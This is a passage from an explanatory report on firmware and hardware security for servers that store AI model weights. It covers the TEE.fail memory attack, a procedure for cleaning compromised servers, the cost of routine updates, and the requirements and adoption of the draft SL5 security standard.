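In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Their device, which cost less than $1,000 to build, fits between a server's DDR5 memory and its motherboard and records the encrypted traffic. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address identically, and these patterns helped the researchers recover a key that Intel's processors use to sign attestation reports. With that key, they could make an unprotected machine look protected. They also showed that this undermines NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing, which relies on the processor's reports.

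Some attacks require physical access to the server. A technician at a cloud provider could carry them out, as could someone who intercepts a server before delivery, but an intruder on the network could not. Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of their protections, and Thiergart and colleagues make the same point about commercial AI chips in general. An AI developer that keeps its weights on servers in someone else's building therefore has to trust the people who can open them.

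### Cleaning a compromised server

A suspect component's own report that it has been repaired can't be trusted, as iLOBleed's faked updates showed. The repair has to start from something the attacker could not change. A root-of-trust chip that restores firmware from a protected copy may be enough if it covers all of the component's code and settings. Otherwise, a technician has to rewrite the flash chip with an attached programming device while the server is off, or replace the motherboard.

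The order of work also matters, because the management controller and the host can each rewrite the other's firmware on some servers. If the operator cleans one while the other is running, the infection may come back. A cautious clean-up would go like this:

1. Unplug the server from the mains. Shutting it down leaves the controller running.
2. Read the UEFI and controller flash chips from outside and keep the contents as evidence.
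3. Write clean firmware to both, including any backup copies, before starting either.
4. Replace drives and other devices whose firmware nobody can read back reliably.
5. Reinstall the system over a network the intruder cannot reach.
6. Change every password and key that the server held.

A factory reset does not replace these steps, because it can leave malicious files in place and may restore a factory password that the attacker already knows. Writing to the chips from outside is also slow, and a technician may not be able to copy one server's contents to the next because the chips often hold details unique to each server, such as its serial number.

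The full procedure would be excessive after most break-ins. A ransomware group that used a stolen password has probably not altered any firmware. It makes more sense to follow the procedure when investigators find signs of tampering, or when a state-backed intruder had root on a server that held valuable weights. If only a few servers are affected, replacing them may be cheaper than proving that they are clean.

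Routine updates are easier to justify. Updating a DGX takes about an hour and a half, so for 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each:

1,000 × 8 × 1.5 hours = 12,000 GPU-hours

At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is $36,000, far less than the $78 million RAND cites for training GPT-4. The stronger objection is disruption, because one missing server can stop a large training job and a failed update can leave a machine unable to start. Spare servers let an operator update a few machines at a time, so the choice is mostly between paying for spares and running old firmware for longer.

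### The SL5 draft, its cost and who has adopted it

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard, dated March 2026, goes further than current products. Its firmware requirements focus on AI accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that run models.

| Requirement for accelerators | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, even if the attacker controls the host | Altered GPU firmware, as in MOLE |
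| Check the start-up process in hardware and store fingerprints for attestation | Altered firmware in the GPU's flash |
| Let the accelerator itself block the host from protected memory | Dependence on the main processor, as on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs |
| Check signatures on all code, including the programs that do the calculations | A hostile host that runs its own code to copy out weights |
| Encrypt the links between accelerators | Interception inside or between servers |
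| Resist physical tampering, including during manufacture | Added hardware and attacks on the memory |
| Test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery | Security features that don't work as advertised |

Signed code alone isn't enough for this standard. An attacker might leak data by combining approved operations, and the draft also calls for developers to prevent this. One suggestion is for the accelerator's firmware to accept operations only in an approved order.

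The draft refers to existing US government rules for the start-up checks on other components, such as the host, so it gives less detail about management controllers, for which the evidence of real attacks is stronger than for GPUs. The draft partly compensates by isolating the network that holds the weights from all outside connections. But isolation complicates attestation, because the H100's process relies on NVIDIA's online services. A developer would need its own copies of the expected fingerprints and revocation records, and a safe way to update them.

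The draft gives no prices, but the main burdens are clear from its requirements. Developers would need guarded, shielded buildings. Researchers could not write and run code interactively on the systems that hold the weights. Two authorised people would have to be present in the secure areas, and a manufacturer's technician would need an escort, so even a simple motherboard replacement would take longer. Training one model across several sites might become impractical.

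Chip makers would also have to add the security features before a design goes into production. AI developers can't buy them later, and most have little influence over NVIDIA's plans. One of the draft's open questions is whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

No AI developer has publicly said that it meets the draft SL5 standard. The draft's acknowledgements include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, with a note that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The task force that wrote the draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its planned results include working prototypes and a study of the obstacles to adoption, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

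Less demanding standards may spread sooner. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from July, covers threats to management controllers and UEFI firmware. The draft is voluntary, but the law firm Wiley Rein expects that the final version could end up in government contracts (*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, 2026). In Europe, the standards body ETSI has published a security baseline for the computers that train and run AI models, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026).

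Stricter signature checks also make operators more dependent on manufacturers. If a GPU accepts only NVIDIA's firmware, an operator who finds a flaw has to wait for NVIDIA to fix it. Cloudflare chose OpenBMC for its controllers partly so that it could build and patch the firmware itself. The 2026 login flaws show that open code can have serious mistakes too, but an operator with the source code and signing keys can fix them without waiting for the manufacturer.
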